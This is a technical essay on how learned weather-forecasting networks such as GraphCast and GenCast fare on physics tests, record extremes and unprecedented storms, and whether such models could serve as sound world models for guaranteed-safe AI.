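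Lean and colleagues found other signs that GraphDOP represents the atmosphere consistently. It predicted matching clouds for infrared satellite images, visible images and ground reports, even in the South Pacific, where few people report clouds from the ground. In another experiment, a version of the network given only infrared images from two weather satellites still inferred jet streams and surface pressure patterns, which those satellites don't measure.

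Lean and colleagues also tested whether GraphDOP could separate the state of the atmosphere from how an instrument observes it. Some satellites scan from side to side, and readings at the edge of the scan differ by about 10 degrees from those directly below, because the radiation has passed through more air. When GraphDOP predicted every reading as if the satellite were directly overhead, the difference disappeared and the warm and cold air masses became visible. No satellite could produce that picture, because it can't be directly above every place at once. They leave open whether the network models the passage of radiation or just applies an average correction for each angle.

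### The missing butterfly

In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest because showers and thunderstorms amplify them within hours. When researchers test a weather model for the butterfly effect, they check whether it reproduces this rapid growth.

Tobias Selz and George Craig ran this test on learned models in 2023 and again in 2026. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when Selz and Craig made tiny changes to the starting state, Pangu-Weather did not produce the rapid growth. Neither did Microsoft's Aurora in the later study. Anyone who used these models to estimate how far ahead people could ever forecast the weather would probably get too optimistic an answer.

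The failure does little harm to everyday forecasts. Today's analyses already contain errors large enough that the fast stage is over for the smallest weather systems. A network can therefore score well without reproducing that stage, which is why the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

Chen and colleagues tested newer models that produce ensembles: GenCast, AIFS, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and the hybrid NeuralGCM. They compared 50 forecasts from each with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, all starting on 26 June 2021. They measured how much the two wind components varied across each ensemble, using variance, and did this separately for weather patterns of different sizes. For patterns about 4,000 km across or larger, the differences between a model's forecasts soon grew at the same rate as in the physics-based ensemble.

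For patterns about 400 km across, the differences between members of the physics-based ensemble were at their maximum from the start. The differences in GenCast, AIFS and FourCastNet 3 also started near that level and stayed there. NeuralGCM's started more than ten times smaller and did not catch up, although they should have done so quickly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the newer models still struggle with the fast early growth of small errors. The evidence for this is weaker for the three pure networks, because their differences started near the maximum.

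Their results on energy are clearer. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, energy passes on balance from smaller motions to larger ones. In the physics-based ensemble, the small motions accordingly lost energy over several days. In GenCast and AIFS they gained it, and in FourCastNet 3 the change stayed near zero. All three had realistic amounts of energy at each size of motion, unlike early learned models. The newer training methods therefore fixed the blurring but not the transfer of energy.

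Chen and colleagues suspect that GenCast and AIFS go wrong because they draw separate random numbers for each grid point, which adds small-scale energy at every step. NeuralGCM, which calculates large-scale motion from equations, came closest to the right energy transfer but had too little energy in small motions. All these results come from a single starting date, and those for AIFS come from the first version of its ensemble, which ECMWF has since replaced.

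These studies disagree less than they seem to. Hakim and Masanam tested how large patterns respond to a disturbance, which learned models reproduce well. The models do worst with small, fast motions, which their grids barely resolve and their training does little to correct. A network seems to learn the physics that lowers its loss, but it need not learn the rest. Schmidt goes further, arguing mainly from the models' unreliable responses to a warmer ocean that they learn correlations "which they assume persist" rather than physics. That seems too strong for the observation-trained models, which learned the balance between wind and pressure without being given it, but he is right that a relation learned from data need not hold outside it.

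### Physical features inside the networks

Another approach is to look inside the network. GraphCast describes the weather around each corner of its mesh with 512 numbers, and a single number usually has no clear meaning, because it responds to several unrelated things. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, separated these mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers also use on language models. It rewrites each list h as

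h ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The vectors w, called features, are the same everywhere, while the amounts a change with the weather. Only a few of the amounts can be nonzero at any one place, so the autoencoder has to find features that each account for a lot on their own. The researchers can then map where a feature is active and compare the map with the weather. Some of the features they found in GraphCast match recognizable physical phenomena.

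*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) does this for cyclones, and ranks features by a score called F1. Suppose a feature is active at 100 places, 60 of which are inside cyclones, and cyclones cover 80 places in all. Its precision is 60/100 = 0.6 and its recall is 60/80 = 0.75. F1 combines the two as

2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.67.

A perfect match would score 1.

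A high score shows that GraphCast's internal numbers contain information about where cyclones are, but not whether or how GraphCast uses it. To find out, researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the forecast storm changed as physics predicts. The features are also partly arbitrary, since autoencoders trained on the same data can produce different ones. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026), which proposes a more flexible autoencoder, says it "remains unclear" whether weather networks learn physical concepts that they reuse or rely on scattered correlations that people cannot easily inspect.

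Researchers at ECMWF used methods from data assimilation to study GraphDOP. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) concludes that the model captures "real and physically meaningful processes". Forecasting centres already use such methods to find faulty instruments and weaknesses in their physics-based models, so these methods may be more immediately useful than a list of features.

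### Has anyone read an explicit model out of a network?

GraphCast is explicit in the trivial sense that anyone can download its parameters and write out the whole calculation, but a formula with 36.7 million fitted numbers is no use to someone who wants to check it. Extracting a useful explicit model from it would mean finding a much shorter set of equations that forecasts nearly as well and whose parts people can test one by one.

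None of the studies of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GraphDOP has done this. The dynamical tests show how a network responds to chosen disturbances, and the autoencoders help researchers label some of its internal numbers. ECMWF's calculation of f comes closest to recovering a law, but the researchers already knew the equation and took only the winds and geopotential from the network, so they could not have used the method to discover an unknown equation.

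The difficulty may not be permanent, and few of these studies were trying to extract equations. But for now, a verifier that needs readable equations cannot get them by translating the best forecasting network. Someone would have to write or search for an explicit model separately, and could at most use the network to check that model's predictions.

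## How do learned models fare when the weather has no precedent?

A network that has learned only part of the atmosphere's physics can still forecast well when the weather resembles its training data. Weather unlike anything in that data, called out-of-distribution weather, is harder for it to forecast. In a record heatwave, a physics-based model's tuned constants may no longer fit, but the laws of motion still apply. Physics-based models should therefore have an advantage in record-breaking weather, and a large study in April 2026 seemed to confirm this.

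### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in each land grid cell outside Antarctica. They then found where and when these records were broken in 2018 and 2020. For 2020 they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate events is far smaller, because one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

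Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi, a model from Shanghai, forecast both temperature and wind better than HRES at most lead times, and Pangu-Weather forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors than all three at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in short forecasts and narrowed beyond five days. HRES did better even though the learned models had the advantage of starting from ERA5, which draws on later observations.

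The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if each model's forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in its training data. They also forecast too few records and so missed many that occurred, while HRES forecast about as many as its own analyses contained. The learned models tended to make errors on the same events, which limits what a forecaster could gain by consulting all three.

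In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, a co-author of the study, calls it a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, an Uppsala researcher who was not involved in the study, points out in the same article that the three learned models belong to an "older generation" that forecasts a single outcome.

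Two replies in October 2026 developed that objection: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, and *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues. Both argue that single forecasts are pulled towards the average, which blurs them and makes them understate extremes even if the network has no ceiling on the values it can predict.

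Suppose that on many days the best possible forecast for a town is 38 degrees, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and that the record is 40. The temperature passes 40 on about 16% of these days and averages 41 on them, so the forecast is 3 degrees too low on average. On the days that break the record by at least 2 degrees, the temperature averages 42.7, so the forecast is 4.7 degrees too low on average. The shortfall grows with the margin only because the days were chosen by how hot they turned out to be.

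This explains the learned models' bias better than it explains why they did worse than HRES. If HRES forecasts were random picks from the same range of possibilities, they would also average 38 on the record days, and their random error would make their RMSE higher than the learned models'. Either HRES forecasts used better information about those days, or HRES was given an easier test.

HRES also outperformed the learned models when Zhang and colleagues scored both against ECMWF's operational analyses, using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from operational data. Their original comparison may have been easier for HRES. They chose the records from ERA5 and scored the learned models against ERA5, but scored HRES against the operational analyses. Those analyses were slightly less extreme for heat and cold on the same occasions, so HRES had less extreme values to match.

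Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid. Two days ahead, all three learned models had lower errors than HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the lowest errors when scored against the operational analyses. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on the observed records with either reference. The original finding is therefore best supported for wind, while for temperature it depends on the choice of reference.

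ERA5 and the operational analyses disagree a great deal about records. Using the same historical limits for both, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analyses, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

### The same test for ensembles

Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, on heat over land in 2022. They judged the forecast probabilities with the Brier score,

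(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it stands, and lower is better. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's average score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better.

Those figures come from scoring the forecasts against the operational analyses. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the learned models' advantage shrank, and the physics-based ensemble did better at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored them against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. On that test, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. GenCast was 7% and 16% better.

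Wessel and colleagues counted records against the years up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 they tested had trained on data through 2021, so some of those records were already within its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured records against 1979 to 2021, which removes this problem. They tested WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, a small version of GenCast and U-Cast, using a form of the CRPS that counts only the part of a forecast beyond the old record.

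Measured against ERA5, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at every lead time tested, from two to ten days. Two days ahead, they were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. By day ten, their advantage had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind records, but the small GenCast was 29% worse than the ensemble two days ahead.

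Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the old record, based on how much each month's extreme varies from year to year. The learned models' lead for heat two days ahead rose to between 55% and 62%, but only 28 cases of such heat remained, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the lead came from occasions when no such extreme occurred, because the physics-based ensemble predicted these extremes about eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5. In the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's full range of forecasts scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. For extreme cold, the learned models did better both overall and in the 203 cases where it occurred.

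These results refute the general claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond a local record. They are much weaker evidence about heat that breaks a record by a wide margin, where any limit on what the models can forecast would be clearest.

### Storms removed from the training data

A local record may not be new to a model trained on the whole globe. A temperature of 40°C was unprecedented in London until 2022, but ERA5 contains many such days in Spain. To test whether a model can forecast weather unlike any in its training data, researchers have to control what that data contains.

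In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet, an early Nvidia model, could forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. For one training set, they took ERA5's maps for 1979 to 2015 and removed every map on which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the maps and roughly all hurricanes and typhoons of Category 3 and above. For a control set, they removed a quarter of the maps at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each set and had them forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

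The control networks did about as well as networks trained on the full data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day, almost all their forecasts had the pressure falling to the 970 hectopascals that mark a Category 5 storm in ERA5. The networks trained without strong storms forecast only a moderate Category 3. Across the 20 storms, the pressure in their typical forecast barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When they started from a map containing a storm stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken.

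The usual scores would not have revealed this failure to a forecaster, because the same networks predicted storm tracks, weaker storms and global weather about as well as the others.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean at a time. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms, but with strong Atlantic ones, still forecast that Pacific storms would intensify, in many cases to well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Removing the strong Atlantic storms instead gave similar results.

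The training set without strong tropical storms still contained many deep storms from higher latitudes, with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but they did not help FourCastNet forecast strong hurricanes. The higher-latitude storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while hurricanes get theirs from the heat released by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about one kind of storm in a new region, but not to stronger storms of that kind.

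*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes translocation, in which a model applies what it learned from similar events in other regions, from extrapolation, in which it forecasts events stronger than any in its training data. The paper examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km square. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm. FuXi got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

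ERA5 contains many similar storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere that brought at least as much rain, and Sun and colleagues conclude that GraphCast and AIFS learned from them. They found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. This evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment because they did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, which would have cost too much. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai flood quite accurately.

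This distinction helps reconcile the studies of records with the cyclone experiment. Most local records probably have a counterpart from another region in the training data, so a model can forecast them by translocation. An event stronger than any of its kind in the training data requires extrapolation, which the evidence suggests learned models do poorly.

That evidence is still narrow, because it comes from one early model that makes single forecasts. The test was also severe, since networks trained on storms no stronger than Category 2 had to forecast Category 5. A real storm without precedent would usually exceed the old maximum by less. Results from newer ensembles do not settle whether learned models can extrapolate. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that GenCast and WeatherNext 2 located cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble in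 2025 but still underestimated their peak winds. WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts intensity well, but it was trained on records of past storms, so its success is not evidence of extrapolation.

One reason to expect trouble is that FourCastNet had not learned a basic relation between a cyclone's wind and its pressure. Above the lowest layer of air, and averaged around the storm, the two satisfy approximately

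g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the centre, V the wind around the centre, g gravity, and f the term for the earth's rotation. At 20 degrees north and 50 km from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires the surface to fall by about 5.4 metres per kilometre towards the centre. Half that wind requires only 1.4 metres. ERA5's Category 5 storms fit the equation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 km of the centre, even with the full training data. A network can evidently forecast a familiar storm without this relation, but the relation is what links the wind and pressure of a stronger one.

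### A warmer ocean

A changing climate is a harder test, because conditions shift everywhere at once, so data from other regions can't supply the missing examples. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned or partly learned models of the atmosphere. Almost all were trained on ERA5 data from within the period 1979 to 2014. Each then simulated the weather from late 1978 to 2024, given only the observed ocean temperatures, sea ice and sunlight.

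In this historical test, most of the learned models had smaller average errors than a physics-based climate model from NOAA. They had an advantage because they were trained on ERA5, which was also the reference. Henn and colleagues then raised the ocean temperature everywhere by 2 degrees in one run and by 4 in another. Physics-based models predict that this would warm the air over the ocean by about the same amount, and the air over land by more.

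The learned models' results varied widely. The hybrid NeuralGCM came fairly close to NOAA's model. DLESyM, a pure network, also came fairly close, but its developers fill in ocean temperatures over land by interpolation and raised those values too, which may have helped. Two versions of ArchesWeather warmed, but without the extra warming over land. The other three pure networks, ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5, warmed too little over the ocean and cooled the land, which is physically implausible.

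Some of this cooling over land could come from how the developers handled missing data. Ocean temperature has no value over land, so cBottle's developers filled in 17 degrees and left it there when they warmed the ocean. But ArchesWeather also used fixed values and did not cool the land, and ACE2.1 cooled it without them, so Henn and colleagues think the design of the networks must also matter. Nobody has observed a uniformly warmer ocean, so the physics-based result, though supported by theory, is only the best available guide.

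None of the eight models responds to carbon dioxide, because the rules of the comparison excluded it as an input. Carbon dioxide has risen so steadily that a network could use it as a clock and memorize when particular events, such as major El Niños, took place. Including it causes another problem, because it has risen together with the temperature of the ocean. Suppose that

land warming = a × ocean warming + b × rise in carbon dioxide,

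and that over the whole record both rise by one unit while the land warms by 1.5 degrees. The record then shows only that a + b = 1.5. A network with a = 1 and b = 0.5 fits it exactly as well as one with a = 0 and b = 1.5. If the ocean alone warms by four units, the first network predicts 4 degrees of warming over land and the second predicts none.

ACE2, an earlier model in the same family as ACE2.1, takes carbon dioxide as an input. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, found that it reproduced the warming over land since 1981. When they held carbon dioxide fixed and let the ocean warm as observed, the land warming disappeared. In a similar test, physics-based models still produced about two thirds of their land warming, 0.60 degrees over 34 years instead of 0.90. ACE2 had matched the record by relying on carbon dioxide, when most of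 the land warming should have come from the ocean.

Baxter and colleagues also found that most of the learned models reproduced the observed cooling of the lower stratosphere, although their inputs included neither the carbon dioxide nor the ozone changes that caused it. cBottle reproduced a regular reversal of the winds in the tropical stratosphere, but only for the years in its training data.

Schmidt calls the learned models' responses to such tests "mostly unreliable". He adds that many models that score well on familiar data fail to conserve energy when something forces the climate to change. This fault can be hard to notice in a weather forecast because the error has little time to build up. The air above one square metre needs roughly 10 million joules to warm by 1 degree. If a model wrongly adds 1 watt per square metre and nothing offsets it, the air warms by less than 0.1 degrees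 in a ten-day forecast but by about 3 degrees in a year.

Forecasting skill may come partly from leaving physics out. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to work out earlier weather from later weather. It remained skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a forward version. A physics-based model run backwards should fail quickly, because friction and mixing erase small differences, and reversing them makes tiny errors grow rapidly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the training data leaves out the small, fast motions where errors grow quickest, so the networks learn the average effect of those motions on larger weather without the rapid error growth. Leaving out that error growth helps forecasting, but it also makes a good forecast score weak evidence that a model will respond to new conditions as physics requires.

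Schmidt has a simpler explanation for the warm-ocean results. In ERA5, the weather a few hours ahead usually resembles the present weather, so a network learns to rely heavily on persistence. If the ocean suddenly becomes warmer, the network keeps the air close to its previous state, whereas a physics-based model lets the ocean heat the air. The training data rarely includes air that is far out of balance with the ocean below, because real oceans change slowly and the air has time to adjust.

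As a remedy, researchers at a workshop in late 2026 discussed training on sudden, nearly random patterns of ocean temperature that could never occur in nature. Persistence would then fail often enough in training for the network to learn how the ocean affects the air. Schmidt says some results from the workshop suggest this may work, though much of the research presented there is still unpublished. For extremes, Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest adding record-breaking events from climate simulations to the training data. Both methods need a physics-based model to generate the examples, so the learned model could extrapolate only as well as that model does.

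### How far physics-based models miss

Physics-based models also do badly on extremes. In Wessel and colleagues' test, 39% to 45% of heat records in 2022, depending on the lead time, were hotter than all 50 forecasts in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For the two learned ensembles, the range was 9% to 21%. The average of the physics-based forecasts was off by 2.8 to 4.1 degrees on these records, compared with 1.4 to 2.9 degrees for the learned ones. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier.

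Much of this error is systematic and easy to reduce. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of the records. But the corrected forecasts predicted about 40% more records than occurred. At individual weather stations, where local conditions matter more, all the ensembles did worse. The uncorrected physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63% of the records and the learned ones missed 50% to 52%, so the hottest forecast in any of them was not a safe upper limit.

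Physics-based climate models have large errors too, even in conditions that scientists have observed. Baxter and colleagues report that these models overestimate recent warming high in the tropical atmosphere by almost a factor of two, probably because of how they represent clouds and rising air. ACE2 matches the observed warming more closely, but the match disappears when its carbon dioxide input is held fixed.

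## Is a more accurate forecaster a better basis for a safety guarantee?

Weather models are judged by how small their errors usually are. A safety guarantee needs a world model whose claims hold even on unusual days. Better accuracy can help, but it isn't enough, and sometimes a model with a larger average error is a better basis for a proof.

Ammann illustrates the difference between soundness and completeness in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* with a model that claims only that a temperature will be less than 50 degrees. If that claim is true, it is enough to prove that the safety rule "never above 50 degrees" will be met. The model is then sound, but it is not complete because it doesn't give the exact temperature. Ammann argues that guarantees need soundness and can often do without completeness.

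Suppose instead that an engineer has to apply the same rule, which protects a transformer in a power grid, using an ordinary forecast. The transformer's forecast temperature this afternoon is 48 degrees, and forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 1.5 degrees. The limit is 2 degrees above the forecast, or 2/1.5 = 1.33 standard errors, so the chance of a breach is about 9%. But if the model underpredicts rare heat by 2 degrees and today is one of those rare hot days, the forecast should have been 50 degrees and the chance of a breach is 50%.

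The model's average error would hardly reveal this bias. If rare heat comes on 1% of days, a 2-degree bias on those days raises the RMSE over all days from 1.50 to only √(1.5² + 0.01 × 2²) = 1.51 degrees. A second model with an RMSE of 1.6 degrees and no such bias would rank lower, although its forecasts would give the engineer warning of the rare heat.

A sound model can also be too vague to use. "Less than 70 degrees" may be just as true as "less than 50", but it would never let the engineer switch the transformer on. Accuracy helps here because a modeller who knows more about the transformer can state a tighter limit that is still true.

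Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness more exactly. In simplified form, let f be what really happens to a state x in one step, and let g be the model's rule for turning a set A of possible states into the set of possible next states. The model is sound if, for every x and A,

x in A implies f(x) in g(A).

For example, suppose the model limits the transformer's warming to between 0.2 and 0.5 degrees a minute. If the transformer starts at 40 degrees, it will be between 42 and 45 degrees after ten minutes and between 44 and 50 after twenty. The range widens, but the real temperature stays inside it as long as the one-minute limits are correct.

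In a chaotic system the range widens much faster. If errors double every two days, an uncertainty of half a degree grows to 16 degrees after ten days. A sound ten-day forecast for a town could therefore add little to what people already know about the season.

Many useful models are accurate without being sound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but the developers found that approximating it with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has proved a limit on the error in that approximation.

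### Where the two forecasters stand

On the scale of world models by Dalrymple and colleagues, GraphCast is near Level 1 and the IFS is closer to Level 3. Level 1 describes a black box, which slightly exaggerates how opaque GraphCast is, because researchers have begun to experiment on its internal features. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* describes changing the features associated with deepening storms, then comparing the resulting forecast with the unchanged one and with ERA5. As a control, the researchers change features that are active about as often but have no physical link to the storm. They also look for features that stay fixed to the same points of GraphCast's mesh when all the weather is moved to a different longitude, since such features can't be responding to the weather alone. Experiments like these can show what a feature does in a forecast, but a Level 3 audit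 would have to cover everything that affects the forecast, which is far more than a selection of features.

We can read the IFS, but reading a model does not prove it sound. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, because natural systems are never closed. For example, a volcano can erupt and put particles into the upper air that the forecast did not include. A good record doesn't prove a model correct either, because a wrong model can also correctly predict rain. GraphCast and the IFS often forecast the same storm using quite different calculations.

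This objection is weaker against Level 4 than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues want a mathematical proof that a model follows from the fundamental laws of physics. They rely on physicists' evidence for the laws themselves, and would require the AI system to stay within conditions where that evidence is good. They grant that even perfect laws would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

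The contest between learned and numerical weather models didn't test a safety guarantee, because neither kind of model offered one. Meteorologists compared average errors and the quality of probabilities, and didn't ask either model for a limit that the weather would never pass. The closest thing to such a limit was the range of an ensemble's forecasts, but many heat records in 2022 were above the hottest forecast in both kinds of ensemble.

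### Small chances of error over many steps

A proof can still be worth something if the model is occasionally wrong. Suppose a verifier has proved that a plan meets the specification for n steps according to the model, and at each step the model has a chance of at most e of being wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the plan should then meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

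(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this is about 37%. A model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore supports only a weak guarantee over a thousand steps. The true figure may be higher, because a wrong prediction need not lead to harm. The formula also assumes that the chance of error at each step is still at most e, given that the model was right at every earlier step.

To raise the guarantee to 99% over the same thousand steps, e would have to be about 0.00001. Testing can hardly establish a number that small. To be 95% confident of it, engineers would need about 300,000 independent tests without an error, which is more than 800 years of daily forecasts. The tests would also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that they may not, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. Their example is a self-driving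 car that tests well until human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

### Error bars that come with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, already provides one kind of guarantee for neural networks. It uses a forecaster's past errors to put a range around its next forecast, and it can be applied without knowing how the forecaster works.

Suppose a town has 99 past forecasts to learn from and wants a range that contains the real temperature 90% of the time. Someone sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 3 degrees. If the next forecast is 20 degrees, the range is 17 to 23. This works because the new error is equally likely to take any place in the order among all 100 errors, so there is a 90% chance that it will be among the smallest 90. In general, for n past forecasts and an accepted miss rate α, the right error to take is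 number

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Gopakumar, Oskarrson and colleagues (2024), in *Valid Error Bars for Neural Weather Models using Conformal Prediction*, applied conformal prediction to a network that forecasts weather for the Nordic region. The network's own 90% ranges contained the right value 75% of the time, and the method raised this to 91%. The network was trained on forecasts from a physics-based system and tested against similar ones, so the 91% refers to agreement with that system, not with measured weather.

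The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of old ones. Gopakumar and colleagues took their past errors from September 2021 and tested the ranges on September 2022 to keep the season the same. If they had tested the ranges in January, or in a September much hotter than any before, the new errors would not have been exchangeable with the old ones. The calculation would have given the same range, but the 90% guarantee would no longer have held.

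A newer version of the method can adjust to changing conditions. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, applied it to GenCast, AIFS and the hybrid NeuralGCM, whose ranges were generally too narrow. The method adds some padding c to both ends of each range and updates it once the real weather is known:

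new c = old c + η(miss − α).

Here "miss" is 1 if the weather fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η at 1 degree and α at 0.1, a miss adds 0.9 degrees of padding and a hit removes 0.1. One miss therefore balances nine hits. Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives

share of misses = α + (last c − first c)/(ηT).

As long as c stays within bounds, the last term shrinks towards zero and the share of misses approaches 10%, even if the climate changes. In tests on data from 2022 to 2024, the average share of misses came within 0.1 percentage points of the 10% target after about a month.

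But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. If a tenth of all days are dangerously hot, a forecaster could miss all of them, get every other day right and still score exactly 90%. Asch and colleagues checked days above the 95th percentile for the place and date and found that the original ranges did worse there than on ordinary days. Padding the ranges helped with extreme heat but only marginally with extreme rain, and they state that the guarantee does not hold for extremes. The method also widens the range only after a miss, which may already have burned out a transformer.

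Safety specifications also tend to cover many places at once, while Asch and colleagues adjust the range for each place separately. If ten towns each have a 90% range and their errors are independent, all ten stay within range only 35% of the time. Safety also calls for low miss rates, which require many past forecasts. For a miss rate of one in a million, the simpler method needs at least 999,999 comparable forecasts, which would take over 2,700 years to collect at one a day.

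With conformal prediction, a forecaster with smaller errors gets narrower ranges for the same guarantee. The method works equally well with a physics-based model or a neural network. When people repeat a decision often and a single miss does little harm, the more accurate learned forecaster is probably the better basis for a guarantee.

### What would happen if we did this?

A weather forecaster, unlike the world model in guaranteed safe AI, rarely has to predict the effects of an action, because people have hardly any way to control the weather. ERA5 also contains almost no examples of people trying to do so.

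Predicting the effect of an action is harder than predicting which things usually occur together. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws the standard distinction between predicting Y when we see X and predicting Y when we do X. Ordinary machine learning can generally make only the first kind of prediction. For example, a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one.

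The confusion could do harm in a power grid. Suppose operators shut down an exposed line on 90 of 100 stormy days, and outages follow on 18 of them. They leave it on for the other 10 stormy days, and 4 have outages. They also leave it on for all 900 calm days, and 9 have outages. Shutting down the line halves the risk in a storm, from 40% to 20%. But a model that predicts outages only from whether the line is on would put the risk at 20% with the line shut down and 1.4% with it on, and an AI system using that model would keep the line on in every storm.

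Recording the storms would fix this example, but not if the operators had also acted on something unrecorded, such as a warning from a repair crew. More data of the same kind would not solve the problem either. *CAFE* (2026), which presents a method for predicting the results of choices that nobody made, points out that different causal models can fit the same observations perfectly and still give different predictions of what would have happened under another choice. The networks that could not separate the effects of carbon dioxide from those of a warmer ocean had a similar problem.

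An explicit model has an advantage here because engineers can put a new action into the equations and calculate its effects. But the calculation is only as accurate as the equations, and a formula fitted to data may fail under an action its developers never considered.

In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) used GenCast to look for interventions, in the form of changes to temperature and wind, that would reduce the rain in 219 cases of extreme rain from 2022. When they optimized for less rain and little else, the forecast rain in the target area fell by 95%. In some cases it vanished without any increase nearby, which is physically unrealistic. When they kept the changes closer to weather that GenCast would normally produce, the forecast rain fell by 31% to 85%, and some of it moved to neighbouring areas, as one would expect.

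The second set of answers looks better, but nobody knows whether it is right. No one made the changes in the real world, so there is no real weather to score the forecasts against. Ueyama and colleagues found that some of the changes also reduced rain in GraphCast. This is modest support, because GraphCast and GenCast both learned from ERA5 and may share the same mistakes. Ueyama and colleagues say that a physics-based model would provide a more rigorous test but would be difficult to set up.

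### When a planner searches the model

A typhoon takes the same track whether or not a model forecasts it well, so the model's average error on past storms is a fair guide to its error on the next one. Average error is a poorer guide when an AI system uses a model's predictions to choose among plans. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe, partly because a search over plans tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

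This effect can be large in the transformer example. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 schedules, each of which would actually heat the transformer to 51 degrees. The model's errors are independent and unbiased, with the same standard error of 1.5 degrees. The planner picks the schedule with the lowest forecast, which will typically be about 46 degrees, or 3.24 standard errors too low. The model is as accurate as before, but the planner has picked the schedule whose temperature it underestimates most. Going by the standard error, the engineer would put the chance of a breach at about 1 in 200, even though a breach is certain.

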